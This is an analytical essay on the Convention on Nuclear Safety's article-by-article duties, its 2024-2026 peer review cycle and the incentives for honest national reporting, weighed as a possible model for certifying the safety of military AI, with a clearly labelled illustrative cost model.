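# The Convention on Nuclear Safety's peer review as a model for certifying the safety of military AI

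## What the Convention requires and what is proposed for military AI

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power plants. Governments adopted it in Vienna on 17 June 1994, and it has been in force since 24 October 1996. By April 2026 it had 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Every three years, each party writes a national report on how it keeps its plants safe. Other parties read the report and send questions, and delegates then discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the secretariat for the meeting. The treaty gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a plant. It contains no penalties and does not limit how many reactors a state may build.

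These features make the Convention a candidate model for military artificial intelligence (AI). A government that would refuse any cap on its autonomous weapons may still want them to hit the right targets and stay under their operators' control, and it has some reason to want the same of its rivals' weapons. A treaty modeled on the Convention would have each state certify that its military AI follows certain safety practices, but would leave the state free to build and deploy what it likes.

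### From Chernobyl to the treaty

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried radioactive fallout across much of Europe. People far from the plant bore the consequences of design and operating decisions in which their own governments had no part. Governments first dealt with the aftermath of such accidents. In 1986 they concluded one convention on early notification and another on assistance, but neither governed how a state designs or runs its reactors.

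Countries did not reach an agreement on preventing nuclear accidents until 1994. The IAEA's guide for delegates, *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), traces the Convention to Chernobyl and to the earlier accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), which contains the papers President Bill Clinton sent to the Senate for its consent, gives more detail. In September 1991 the IAEA's member states passed a resolution calling on the secretariat to outline the elements of a convention. Experts met seven times between 1992 and 1994, the agency's board approved a draft in February 1994, and a conference of more than 80 countries settled the text that June.

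The negotiators were especially concerned about older Soviet-designed reactors. The State Department told Clinton that these carried a greater safety risk than newer designs, and that the treaty would give the governments running them a political push to support their new regulators. Strict standards would probably have kept those governments out. The drafters therefore wrote what the preamble calls an "incentive" convention, a treaty of general principles without sanctions that a state can join while its safety institutions are still weak. According to the State Department, the hope was that self-improvement and periodic review would raise every party's level of safety over time. The preamble also leaves responsibility for a plant's safety with the state that has jurisdiction over it, so neighbouring states can raise concerns but have no power to decide.

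### What each party must do

Articles 6 to 19 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) contain the substantive duties. Under Article 7 each party must have national safety requirements, a licensing system that forbids anyone to run a plant without a licence, a system of inspection, and means of enforcement that include revoking the licence. Under Article 8 it must set up a national regulatory body to license and inspect plants, and give it enough authority, expertise, money and staff. The party must also keep an "effective separation" between this body and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy, so that the people who judge a reactor's safety do not take orders from the people who want it running.

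Article 9 gives prime responsibility for safety to the licence holder, usually the company that operates the plant, and requires the state to make sure the holder meets that responsibility. Articles 10 to 13 cover the conditions for meeting it, including adequate money and trained staff throughout a plant's life, and allowance for the limits of human performance.

Article 14 requires that a plant's safety be assessed comprehensively before construction, before commissioning and throughout its life. The assessment must be updated in the light of operating experience and reviewed by the regulatory body. Analysis, surveillance, testing and inspection must then confirm that the plant still matches its design and stays within its operating limits. Each country does this work itself, so a Swedish regulator inspects Swedish plants and the other parties read about the results.

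Article 16 covers emergency plans. Parties must have plans for the site and the area around it, test them routinely, and, for a new plant, test them before the plant runs above a low power level. They must give useful information to their own population and to the authorities of nearby states that an accident could reach. A party with no reactors must also prepare plans for its own territory if it is close enough to be affected by an accident at a neighbour's plant.

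Articles 17 to 19 cover the siting, design, construction and operation of nuclear plants. Before a plant is built, a party must evaluate local hazards and the plant's likely effect on people and the environment. It must also consult neighbouring countries that an accident might affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to make their own assessment. The party must ensure that the plant's design and construction provide several independent layers of protection against a release of radioactive material ("defence in depth") and use technology proven by experience, testing or analysis. The first authorisation to operate must be based on a safety analysis and a commissioning programme. The operator must report significant incidents promptly to the regulatory body, and the parties must ensure that operators and regulators collect the lessons and share the important ones with their counterparts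 abroad.

The wording of these articles is loose. In most of them a party undertakes to "take the appropriate steps to ensure" some result, which is weaker than promising the result, and much of their meaning depends on words such as "adequate" and "reasonably practicable". The treaty text has no numerical threshold for an acceptable accident risk, and the radiation dose limits in Article 15 are those the state itself has prescribed. The State Department acknowledged in the U.S. Senate papers that the Convention does not set out standards that parties must meet. The IAEA publishes detailed safety standards, which parties use as guidance, but the Convention does not make them binding.

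After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed tightening the Convention by amending Article 18, on design and construction. A diplomatic conference considered the amendment in February 2015. The parties left the article unchanged and instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a set of principles to guide them "as appropriate". One principle is that new plants should avoid radioactive releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Parties have since reported on the declaration alongside the articles.

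The Convention covers only a "land-based civil nuclear power plant", together with storage and treatment facilities on the same site. It does not cover enrichment and reprocessing plants, submarine reactors or anything else that belongs to a weapons programme. This military exclusion means that a state with a large nuclear arsenal can fulfil all its duties under the Convention without reporting anything on the arsenal's safety. The treaty also does not limit the size of a state's civil programme. Apart from a heavily qualified clause in Article 6 on closing plants that cannot be brought up to standard, nothing in it stops a state from running a reactor that its own regulator has licensed.

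### One review cycle, from 2024 to 2026

The Convention relies on peer review. Article 5 requires each party to report on the measures it has taken, and Article 20 requires the parties to meet and discuss the reports. The example used here is the tenth and most recent cycle, whose dates come from the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), the public document that the parties adopted at the end of the cycle.

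It began on 5 September 2024 with an organisational meeting. There the parties elected a president (Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan) and two vice-presidents, from Japan and Norway, and divided themselves into seven country groups, in which delegates present and discuss national reports behind closed doors. The method of forming the groups was new and is set out in the IAEA's current review guidelines (*《核安全公约》审议过程细则*, 2025). The secretariat first sorts the parties into four categories: large nuclear programmes, small ones, parties without a programme that choose to report more fully, and parties without a programme that report the minimum. It then draws names at random and assigns them to the groups in turn, starting with the large programmes. If three of the seven parties with the most reactors are drawn into one group, the draw starts again. This method gives each group a mix of experience and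 prevents parties from choosing their reviewers.

Group 6, for example, had fourteen parties, including Russia, Sweden, Hungary and the Netherlands, which run nuclear plants, and Austria, Chile and Singapore, which do not. Russia and Sweden therefore had a say in the review of each other's reactors. Each group has four officers, including a coordinator who analyses the written questions and a rapporteur who drafts the findings. None of the officers may come from a country in the group.

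National reports were due on 1 September 2025. The regulatory body normally writes the report with help from the plant operators. In the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), the parties describe the task as a self-assessment in which the author should go through the treaty article by article, separate what the law requires from what has been done to implement it, and address whatever the last review raised. The suggested length is about 150 pages for a party with operating plants. Parties without plants write much less, mainly on their laws, regulator and emergency plans. This guidance is advisory, and under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) each party may choose the form, length and structure it believes necessary.

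The other parties then had until 15 December 2025 to post written questions and comments on a secure website. Any party may question any report, including those from outside its own group. Fifteen weeks is a short time to read them all. Thirty-seven parties had plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down, and at 150 pages each, their reports alone would come to about 5,500 pages. A late question lapses unless the questioned state and the group's chair both agree to take it. The coordinators sorted the questions by article and looked for themes, while the rapporteurs started drafting findings. The parties had until 16 March 2026 to post written answers. Sweden asked 99 questions and answered 127.

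The review meeting ran from 13 to 24 April 2026. After a short opening plenary, the country groups met on five days. Each session follows a fixed order. The party under review gives a presentation and responds to the written questions, and the other members may then ask more questions in a discussion. The group then works through the rapporteur's draft and agrees on a country review report. Delegates from another group can join the discussion of a report if they sent substantive written questions on it, and any other party can watch without speaking.

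In the second week the rapporteurs presented their groups' findings to a plenary session, where each party could reply to the comments on its report. The parties also discussed problems many of them shared, including ageing workforces, extreme weather and the use of AI in nuclear safety work. On the last day they adopted the summary report and set the next review meeting for 9 to 20 April 2029. Article 21 allows at most three years between meetings. The parties have exceeded that limit once, when they called off the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and combined it with the next one in March 2023, six years after the seventh meeting.

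### What a review produces

Country groups sort their findings under fixed headings. The table gives each heading's meaning in 2026, the totals for all seven groups, and Sweden's results, which come from the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026).

| Finding | Meaning | Total in 2026 | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A difficult issue or demanding task for the party, or a weakness it needs to remedy | 164 | Two, one of them how to divide the regulator's staff between licensing new reactors and supervising old ones |
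| Suggestion | An area for improvement, with an action needed to implement the Convention better | 57 | One, on developing its system of technical support organisations |
| Area of good performance | A practice worth commending, even if other parties already have it | 207 | Four, one of them on strengthening reactor containments against steam explosions |
| Good practice | A new or revised practice that at least one party has proved, that few others have adopted and that similar programmes could use | 22 | None |

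The definition of a challenge covers both difficult work that a competent regulator has ahead of it, such as preparing to license new reactors, and defects that ought not to exist, so the total of 164 does not show how many were defects. The party under review has often named its own challenges before the group meets, as the parties acknowledge in the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), the previous edition of the review guidelines. The parties noted in 2026 that methods and outcomes still differed from group to group, despite new checklists for awarding good practices and areas of good performance.

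Still, each party has to account at the next meeting for what it did about the findings, which puts useful pressure on a state that wants to improve. An earlier review had given Sweden the challenge of building up expertise, at its regulator and in the industry, before new reactors arrived. By the end of 2025 the regulator had 394 employees, up from 315 two years before, and the review group closed the challenge for the regulator. It opened a new one for the wider industry, for which the government had not yet adopted a national strategy for securing skills.

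### Confidentiality, consensus and disputes

Article 27 sets the confidentiality rules. Parties keep their rights under national law to protect information, and the article expressly mentions commercial secrets, national security and the physical protection of plants. If a party shares protected information, the others must respect its confidentiality and use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The content of the debates on national reports is always confidential. The secretariat makes no sound recordings of country group sessions. The IAEA's reason is that delegates will speak more frankly if nobody outside can quote them.

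The rule prevents outsiders from checking how hard the questioning was. They can usually read the national reports. Since the seventh meeting, in 2017, the secretariat has published each report within about 90 days of the review meeting unless the party objects. Country review reports circulate only among the parties, although the Swedish regulator has put Sweden's, marked "Restricted", on its website. In answers gathered for *Nuclear Safety*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, parties raised concerns about limited public access and the lack of performance measures in national reports.

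The summary report is the only document the public is certain to get, because Article 25 requires the parties to adopt it by consensus and publish it. It names parties that failed to file a report or attend the meeting, but under the parties' own guidelines it does not name a party when describing a safety concern. A citizen who lives near a reactor can learn from the 2026 summary that regulators in many countries are short of skilled staff. To find out whether their own country is one of them, they would need its national report, which the government may not have published.

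Country review reports also require consensus. Under the IAEA rules, parties vote only on procedure and in elections, and decide all matters of substance by consensus. The party under review is a full member of its own country group, so it can withhold its agreement from a finding about itself. The finding is then softened, recorded as a disagreement, or omitted. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because there is no public record of the sessions.

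If two parties disagree about what the Convention means or whether one of them has applied it properly, Article 29 provides only for consultation at a meeting of the parties. They cannot take the matter to a court or an arbitrator under the treaty. A party can leave the Convention on a year's notice.

### Safety-only certification and restraint obligations

The proposal for military AI depends on the distinction between safety-only certification and restraint obligations. In a safety-only certification, a national authority attests that military AI meets stated practices for preventing accidents and loss of control, without limiting what the state builds or uses. A restraint obligation is a duty not to build, deploy or use something, or to keep it below a limit.

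An air force might want drones whose software finds and attacks enemy radar stations. For a safety-only certification, a testing authority in the defence ministry might attest that engineers had tested the software under jamming and against civilian radars, that an operator could call off an attack, and that squadrons logged and investigated every mistaken identification. The certificate would not limit how many drones the air force could buy. Under a restraint obligation, the state might promise to field no drone that attacks without a person approving each target. It would break that promise if it fielded a drone that attacked without such approval, even if the drone had passed every safety test.

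The two overlap slightly. A rule against fielding a system before it passes its tests delays some systems, much as Article 7 keeps an unlicensed reactor from operating. But the state's own authority sets the tests and can approve a system whenever it is satisfied, so the rule gives a rival no assurance about how many systems the state fields or how it uses them. The Convention likewise imposes duties on how a party runs its reactors without limiting how many it runs.

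The comparison fails on one point, because the Convention certifies nothing. In the executive summary of Sweden's review, the Convention on Nuclear Safety group made three findings of compliance: Sweden had complied with Article 5 by submitting a report, with Article 24 by attending the meeting, and with Article 20 by giving its presentation and answering questions. The group did not judge whether Swedish reactors were safe or whether Sweden met the duties in Articles 6 to 19. A less well-run country would not have received a verdict on these either, since the review does not pass or fail anyone. Its purpose is to let parties learn from one another's solutions.

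In the nuclear field, the national regulator grants or refuses a licence. Foreign reviewers examine the licensing system but do not decide on the licence. A certificate for a military AI system would resemble the licence, so a treaty that copied the Convention would provide international discussion of how states certify their systems, but not the judgement that makes a certificate worth having. That judgement would require a standard specific enough that a system could fail it, and an authority able to apply the standard to a weapon that its own government wants. Without these, a government's announcement that its AI was "certified" under the treaty would tell its rivals only that it had submitted a report and attended the review meeting.

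How useful the Convention is as a model depends on two questions. The first is whether a shared interest in avoiding accidents has kept parties' reports honest, meaning that they state known safety faults accurately and omit none that matter. Reviewers have little means of detecting an omission. They rely on the party's own report and whatever they happen to know from elsewhere, such as the findings of foreign experts the party chose to invite to its plants. If the reports have been honest, the parties' own motives must explain most of that honesty.

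Under the Convention, states report to one another on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants. The treaty excludes their submarine reactors and warheads, although an accident with either could also harm people in other countries. Even for civil plants, states can withhold information on grounds of national security. For a military AI system, those grounds could cover the test results, the known failures and perhaps the system's existence, which is most of what a safety report would need to contain.

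## Why a state might report its own safety faults

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no inspections or penalties, so a government runs little risk by leaving a known fault out of its national report. The drafters accepted this because they thought governments had their own reasons to be candid. Odette Jankowitsch, an IAEA lawyer and secretary to the expert group that prepared the text, summed up the idea by saying that the "enlightened self-interest" of states would do more for nuclear safety than any outside control under international law. According to Washington's 1997 law review article, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, this idea bridged the gap between governments that wanted mandatory controls and those that refused them.

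Many of the older Soviet-designed reactors that worried the drafters had no emergency core cooling and no structure to contain a release of radioactive material. The governments running them could not have met strict standards. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety* (1994), the experts therefore agreed in October 1992 to aim for a treaty of "incentive character". Under a 1994 annex on procedure, governments that had not met an obligation were expected to describe what they were doing or planning to do about it.

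Jankowitsch and Flakus hoped that the review would trigger a "learning and self-educating mechanism" in each country. In a message to the Senate that accompanied the Department of State (1995) letter on the treaty, President Clinton similarly argued that governments would improve safety at home if they had to show other governments how they were complying.

### What 24 governments wanted in 1993

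While the convention was still a draft, GAO (then the General Accounting Office) interviewed officials from 24 countries about how strict it should be. GAO chose the countries by judgement, not at random. Eighteen of them ran 87 percent of the world's nuclear power plants, and Cuba and Romania were building plants. GAO included Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal, which had no active nuclear programme, because they had neighbours that did.

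Officials from 21 countries, including the United States, wanted general principles and opposed enforcement by an international body. Officials from the other three wanted binding technical standards and a way to verify that states met them, and two of the three wanted compulsory international inspections. GAO did not name these three countries, but none of them had reactors and all had neighbours that did. Of the 21 on the other side, 20 had plants in operation or under construction. In other words, no government in the sample with a plant of its own asked for binding standards. (The governments divided differently over which facilities the treaty should cover.)

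The 21 objected to enforcement mainly because they thought it would infringe their sovereignty. They saw running reactors safely as a national responsibility, and some feared that international standards would conflict with their own laws. An official at the US Department of Energy added that reactors differ too much in design for one detailed set of rules to suit them all. The United States also warned that governments would agree only on "lowest common denominator" standards that the weakest could meet, and that these might be laxer than the rules many regulators already applied.

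Officials from two of the three dissenting countries rejected that warning. They said that Western countries already exceeded the proposed standards and that a minimum was meant to raise standards in the countries below it. Their argument is stronger, since a minimum standard does not prevent anyone from doing more, though an operator might cite it when lobbying for looser rules at home. The three countries also argued that detailed standards would create firm obligations and a way to measure progress.

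The majority's best argument, which several officials made to GAO, was that countries with problem reactors would not sign a treaty with enforcement, and that a treaty without those countries would not improve safety where it was worst. The argument also suited the governments that made it, because avoiding enforcement kept inspectors out of their own plants. But the treaty did attract nearly every country it needed. Lars Högberg, who headed the Swedish nuclear regulator until 1999 and chaired the Convention's first review meeting, reported in KSU (2006), a briefing from the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, that every country with civil power reactors had joined. Nobody tried a treaty with enforcement, so it is impossible to know how many of them would have refused to sign one.

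As a compromise, some governments favoured non-binding standards that reviewers would use as a yardstick. The United States opposed this too, partly because it thought a good review depended more on experience of running reactors than on written standards. GAO was less sure, noting that the draft gave reviewers no measurable criteria and suggesting that benchmarks would help them follow a country's progress.

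The Convention's general principles make it less risky for a party to admit faults, because reporting a weak regulator or an outdated reactor does not expose it to any penalty. General principles also make evasion easier, because a reviewer could disprove almost nothing in a party's claim to have taken "appropriate steps".

### Five reasons for candour, and the polished report

A government that cares about safety has a reason to repair a fault, but it can often do so without telling anyone. Its report for the Convention's peer review can then cover every article and contain only true statements, yet leave out the fault. Washington cites a similar suspicion about on-site reviews, that states may ignore much of the advice because their real aim is to be declared safe. People who expect honest reports have offered at least five reasons why a government might disclose its faults anyway.

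One reason a state might report its own safety faults is that accidents cross borders. Chernobyl's did, even though the plant was then about 250 miles from the nearest international border. This gives neighbours a reason to want honest reports, but it gives the state with the reactor much less reason to write one, because damage abroad falls mostly on other people and the Convention does not make the state pay for it. A government with an anxious neighbour may even find a polished report more useful than a frank one.

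An accident can also damage the nuclear industry in countries that had nothing to do with it. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Burns 2012) describes what followed the disaster in Japan. Germany announced within about three months that it would abandon nuclear power, and Italian voters rejected a plan to revive it. In Japan itself, all fifty of the reactors that could still run were idle at one point in May 2012. China, Britain, Turkey and others carried on with their programmes, but any government that depends on nuclear power still has a reason to question others closely about their safety.

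Publicity about faults can also hurt the industry. A government worried about public confidence in nuclear power will want to prevent accidents, but it and its reviewers will also want to keep alarming faults out of the newspapers. Washington expected some reviewers to tone down their public comments for this reason. Confidential sessions reduce the problem, but they sacrifice public scrutiny, which is one of the pressures that peer review depends on.

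A state that admits a fault may also get help fixing it. By March 1996, the United States had spent about $89 million on the safety of Soviet-designed reactors. When GAO reviewed the Convention again in 1997, a senior IAEA official thought that countries with acute problems might use the review to press for more aid. US officials expected few significant new requests, since donors had already identified what was needed through other channels. The treaty does not promise aid. Washington writes that China and most developing countries considered technical assistance essential to the Convention, while the major industrial countries resisted any duty to provide it.

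The prospect of aid gives a government much more reason to report missing equipment that a donor might buy than to report that a minister overrules the regulator. Rich countries do not expect aid, so this incentive cannot explain honest reports from France, Japan or the United States.

States also have reason to be candid because specialists may see through a false account. In the 1990s the pool of experts for the IAEA's on-site reviews was so small that most of them knew or had heard of one another. Such experts can tell when a description of a familiar reactor makes no sense, but they are much less likely to notice an omission. US officials told GAO in 1997 that countries with many plants might describe them in general terms instead of one by one, which would leave specialists little to contradict.

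The reviewers also have to include the right specialists. US regulators were concerned that the groups planned in 1996 would not put American experts who had spent years working on Soviet-designed reactors in the same group as Russia or Ukraine. Parties can now send questions to any country, but the random draw still decides who takes part in most of the discussion.

In 2001 the European Union (EU) had to judge the safety of reactors in seven countries that wanted to join it, and it borrowed its review procedure from the Convention. Each expert had to say what improvements would be reasonable conditions for a licence if the reactors were in the expert's own country. According to KSU, the experts could draw on IAEA reports, the results of earlier joint projects and an assessment by Western European regulators. They made more than 20 recommendations, and the candidates accepted them all. This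 is good evidence that peers can find faults, but weak evidence that they could do so from a national report alone. The candidates also stood to gain EU membership, a far larger reward than any available at a review meeting.

Finally, writing the report may be useful regardless of who reads it, because officials who have to assess their own safety system may find problems they did not know about. Högberg wrote in KSU that self-assessment, together with the review meetings, had led many countries to improve, including Western ones with long-established programmes. Parties that answered a later GAO survey also singled out preparing the report as useful.

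This is the most believable of the five reasons because it does not require a government to welcome embarrassment. Officials can discover a fault while drafting the report, have it repaired, and leave it out of the final text, so the Convention can make a reactor safer even if the report is not honest.

Better questions might narrow the gap. Washington wanted the parties to follow the IAEA's guidelines for plants that assess their own incidents. Under these guidelines, a plant explains what happened, why nobody prevented it, what might happen next, and how the plant could detect such a problem sooner. A state would find it harder to answer such questions with a summary of its nuclear law and a chart of its regulator's departments.

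### Reviewers who work for governments

Washington treats peer review as a method of securing compliance. It brings together a group of equals and discourages non-compliance through peer pressure and public scrutiny. The practice comes from medicine and the experimental sciences, where a researcher who presents bad data to colleagues may lose a promotion or a grant.

The comparison with science is limited because scientists' peers control things that scientists need, whereas delegates at a review meeting have no similar power over a foreign government. Public scrutiny is also weaker than US officials expected in 1997, when they told GAO that the review would bring safety practices before the "bar of world public opinion". The public summary does not identify the country that a safety concern is about.

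Washington also predicted that reviewers would be too lenient, because they might sympathise with the difficulties of running a nuclear programme or hope for gentle treatment when their own report came up. Washington recommended that the parties reach hard conclusions and name the countries they criticise. The article also recommended small groups and long-serving delegates, because people who meet often care more about one another's opinion. But they may also be more reluctant to embarrass one another, and Washington warned that too much camaraderie could undermine the Convention's legitimacy. Groups are now chosen at random, which makes it harder to trade favours but also keeps delegates from forming the lasting relationships that were supposed to make peer pressure work.

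*Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013) reports that the international lawyer Menno Kamminga judged the treaty disappointing in 1995 and saw a need for expert review as a means of supervision. Kamminga pointed out that it lacked the precise standards of the convention on industrial accidents and the gentle non-compliance procedure of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Although it was described as an "incentive" convention, it also lacked incentive provisions like those in the climate convention.

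Kamminga's point about expert review matters because the Convention's reviewers are officials appointed by their governments, not independent experts. In Vienna they defend their own country's report as well as question others. An official who finds a serious gap in another country's report has to consider relations between the two governments before raising it.

Högberg gave the best reply in KSU, writing that the discussions took place mainly between safety experts, who put "professional group pressure" on one another. The parties similarly called the discussions frank and open in the IAEA's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008). Both judgements come from participants in meetings that nobody else could attend. They also do not contradict Kamminga, because a delegate can be both a safety expert and a state official. Expertise helps a delegate recognise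 a fault, but the delegate's government may still not want it mentioned.

Some parties later moved towards Kamminga's position. At a special meeting in August 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed that outside experts should periodically review each national regulator, and Russia also supported a larger role for international review missions. The treaty still does not require such reviews.

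### A model of the decision to disclose

A small model shows how these motives combine. It is only an illustration, and all the figures in the table are invented.

Suppose that a government has found a fault. Let p₀ be the chance of a serious accident over the next ten years if the government deals with the fault alone, and p₁ the chance if it tells the other parties. L is the loss that an accident would cause to its own country, H is the value of any help it receives, and C is the cost of disclosure. The government discloses the fault if:

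(p₀ − p₁) × L + H > C

The value of p₀ already accounts for any repair the government would make in secret, so the first term counts only the extra safety from telling others, for example because foreign engineers suggest a better repair.

| | Civil reactor with unreliable emergency cooling pumps | Anti-radar drone that picks wrong targets under one type of jamming | Early-warning software that mistakes some rocket launches for attacks |
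|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident if the state acts alone (p₀) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance of accident if it discloses (p₁) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss from an accident (L) | $100 billion | $5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fall in expected loss | $80 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Help received (H) | $10 million | None | None |
| Cost of embarrassment and delay (part of C) | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
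| Cost of exploitation by a rival (part of C) | None | $200 million | $40 million |
| Result | Discloses (90 > 30) | Stays silent (50 < 230) | Discloses (100 > 70) |

The government with the reactor gains $90 million by disclosing the fault and loses $30 million, so it discloses. But if its own engineers could repair the pumps just as well in secret, disclosure would not reduce the risk any further. The government would then gain only the $10 million of help, less than the $30 million it would lose, so it would keep quiet. A rich country that trusts its engineers and expects no aid is close to this position, which is one reason Japan's reports before Fukushima are a useful test.

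The government's decision also depends on the size of the loss. Washington cites a US study from the 1970s that put the property damage from an extreme accident at up to $14 billion. If the loss is $14 billion instead of $100 billion, the expected loss falls by only about $11 million, and the government again does not report the fault.

Disclosing the drone's fault could still improve safety, because neighbouring countries could warn their radar operators and allies might recognise the fault in their own software. If the government considered only accidents and embarrassment, it would disclose, since the $50 million benefit of preventing accidents exceeds the $30 million cost of embarrassment. But a rival that learned which type of jamming confuses the drone could use it in a war. If there is a 2 percent chance of war before the air force can install a repair, and the failure of the drones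 would then cost the country $10 billion, disclosure adds an expected cost of $200 million, which is enough to make the government keep the fault secret.

A rival that cannot trigger the fault may still welcome it, because the rival learns that the drones are less dangerous than it feared. It also has no reason to help repair them. By contrast, few governments gain anything when another country's civil reactor fails.

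The obstacle is smaller for some military systems, such as the early-warning software. A false alarm could start a war that neither side wants, so the rival also has reason to prevent false alarms. Once it knows about the fault, it can announce its rocket launches in advance. The fault is also less useful to the rival in a war, so the expected cost in the table is only $40 million, a 2 percent chance of losing $2 billion. But the margin in favor of reporting is thin. Explaining why the software misreads a launch may reveal something about its sensors, and if that raised the expected cost of exploitation to $80 million, the government would not report the fault.

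The government could wait to report the fault until it had repaired it. A rival could then do little with the information, but reporting would no longer make the government's own system safer. Disclosure would embarrass the government and mainly benefit other states, so it would probably report the fault only if it expected useful reports from them in return.

The same arithmetic shows what the governments disagreed about in 1993. The 21 that opposed enforcement wanted to keep the cost of disclosure low, while the other three wanted verification and enforcement, which would raise the cost of silence. If inspectors had a one-in-two chance of finding the reactor fault, and a government caught hiding it would lose $80 million in foreign cooperation, silence would have an expected cost of $40 million. That is enough to make disclosure worthwhile even if it brought no help or extra safety. For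 the drone, the expected cost of silence would have to exceed $180 million, and the government would first have to let foreign inspectors examine the weapon.

### Four signs of honest reporting

Outsiders cannot observe a government's motives, but they can look for four signs in its reporting.

Filing is the easiest thing to check. A party should submit its report on time, answer the questions it receives and send a delegation to the meeting. A state that does not do this is withholding everything, including its faults. But filing is little indication of what the report contains, and a government with something to hide may be especially careful to meet the deadline.

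A complete report covers every article, every earlier finding and every significant fault that the government knew about when it wrote the report. A reader can check the articles from the table of contents, but needs another source to find missing faults, such as incident reports, the regulator's inspection findings or the results of on-site reviews. The IAEA has kept a database of results from one type of on-site review since 1991.

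Outsiders often cannot judge whether a country's safety report is accurate until an accident or a leak produces independent evidence, so they know most about the reports of countries where something went wrong. Another country may have sent equally misleading reports for decades and avoided exposure by luck.

Self-criticism means that the government names a fault before anyone else does. Admitting that its regulator would like more young engineers does a government almost no harm, since most regulators would. Admitting that a ministry overruled the regulator, or that a plant ran for years with a defective safety system, is much better evidence of honesty, because critics can use it against the government. An admission is weaker evidence if it also serves as a request for foreign money.

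## What filing records and a survey of the parties show

Whether parties file their reports is the easiest sign to check. The closest thing to general evidence on the reports' honesty is a late-2009 survey in which GAO asked governments what they thought of the review process and the reports it produced.

### Who took part in 2026

Of the Convention's 98 parties, 85 filed a national report for the tenth review meeting, 11 of them late. The other 13 did not file one: Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Moldova, Myanmar and Tunisia. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, whether running, under construction or permanently shut down. The table compares the 37 parties that have such a plant with the 61 that do not, using the lists in the Convention on Nuclear Safety summary report.

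| | Parties with a plant (37) | Parties without a plant (61) |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on time | 36 | 38 |
| Filed late | 1 (China) | 10 |
| Filed no report | 0 | 13 |
| Stayed away from the meeting | 0 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 2 (Kazakhstan and Mexico) | 31 |

Every party with a plant filed a report and sent a delegation. This may be because a government with reactors has more to learn from the review about avoiding accidents than one without. But reporting is also easier for a country with reactors, because its regulator's staff already hold most of the information the report calls for. A country without reactors has to find people to write about laws and emergency plans for a danger it may regard as remote. Almost half of the governments that answered GAO's survey said a lack of resources had limited their ability to prepare a report, and half said the same about attending the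 meeting. The US government spent about $725,000 preparing for and taking part in the 2008 meeting.

The records of Moldova and Luxembourg suggest that a country without a nuclear plant takes part in the review if it is concerned about accidents in other countries and can spare the staff. Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine, which both have plants, so it has good reason to ask about their reactors. But in 2026 it filed no report and asked no written questions, and its delegates attended without giving a presentation. Luxembourg, which is much richer and also has neighbours with reactors, became in 2008 the first party without a plant to publish its answers to other countries' questions. The answers were mainly about how it would respond to an accident across the border.

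China's late report is the only filing lapse by a country with reactors, and it is significant because China has one of the largest nuclear programmes in the world. A late report leaves other parties less time to read it and write questions. The parties did not publish the date China filed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was a day late or three months late. They did give a date for Uzbekistan, which had only recently joined. Its report arrived on 2 March 2026, eleven weeks after the deadline for written questions.

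About a fifth of the parties had no review, because 11 stayed away and another 8 came but gave no presentation. The parties acknowledged in their summary that patchy participation made the review less effective, and the presidents of the two previous meetings had noted the same problem. None of these 19 parties has a plant, so the gaps do not conceal a dangerous reactor, but neighbouring countries know less about how these parties would handle an emergency.

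If military AI followed this pattern, the states that build the weapons would take part. Their participation matters most, but it would not make their reports candid.

### Iran, the operator outside the Convention

In June 2011, as Iran prepared to start its first power reactor at Bushehr, IAEA deputy director general Denis Flory said Iran would be the only country operating a nuclear power plant outside the Convention, according to TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011). That is still the case. An IAEA factsheet updated in February 2026 lists Iran as a non-party, and Iran was not among the 98 parties in April. Iran operates one reactor and began building a second at the same site in November 2019, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Six countries have signed the Convention without ratifying it (Algeria, Israel, Monaco, Nicaragua,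 the Philippines and Sudan), and none runs a power reactor. Taiwan, which had six reactors in 2010, is also not a party.

Other governments tried to persuade Iran to join the convention. Officials from several parties told GAO that without Iran's participation they had little or no insight into its civil nuclear programme. Russia was building the Bushehr reactor, and Russian officials said their government might make further help conditional on Iran's joining. In early 2010 an IAEA team reviewed Iran's regulator, visited the nearly finished plant and recommended that Iran join. Iran did not join. Its second reactor is also a Russian design, so Russia evidently did not insist.

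Iran has as much reason to avoid a nuclear accident as any other country with a reactor, and joining the Convention would not have exposed its Bushehr plant to compulsory inspection. So an interest in avoiding accidents is not always enough to make a government join even a treaty this mild. Iran was willing to let foreign experts look at its regulator and its plant, so it may have objected less to safety advice than to answering questions from every other party, including the United States.

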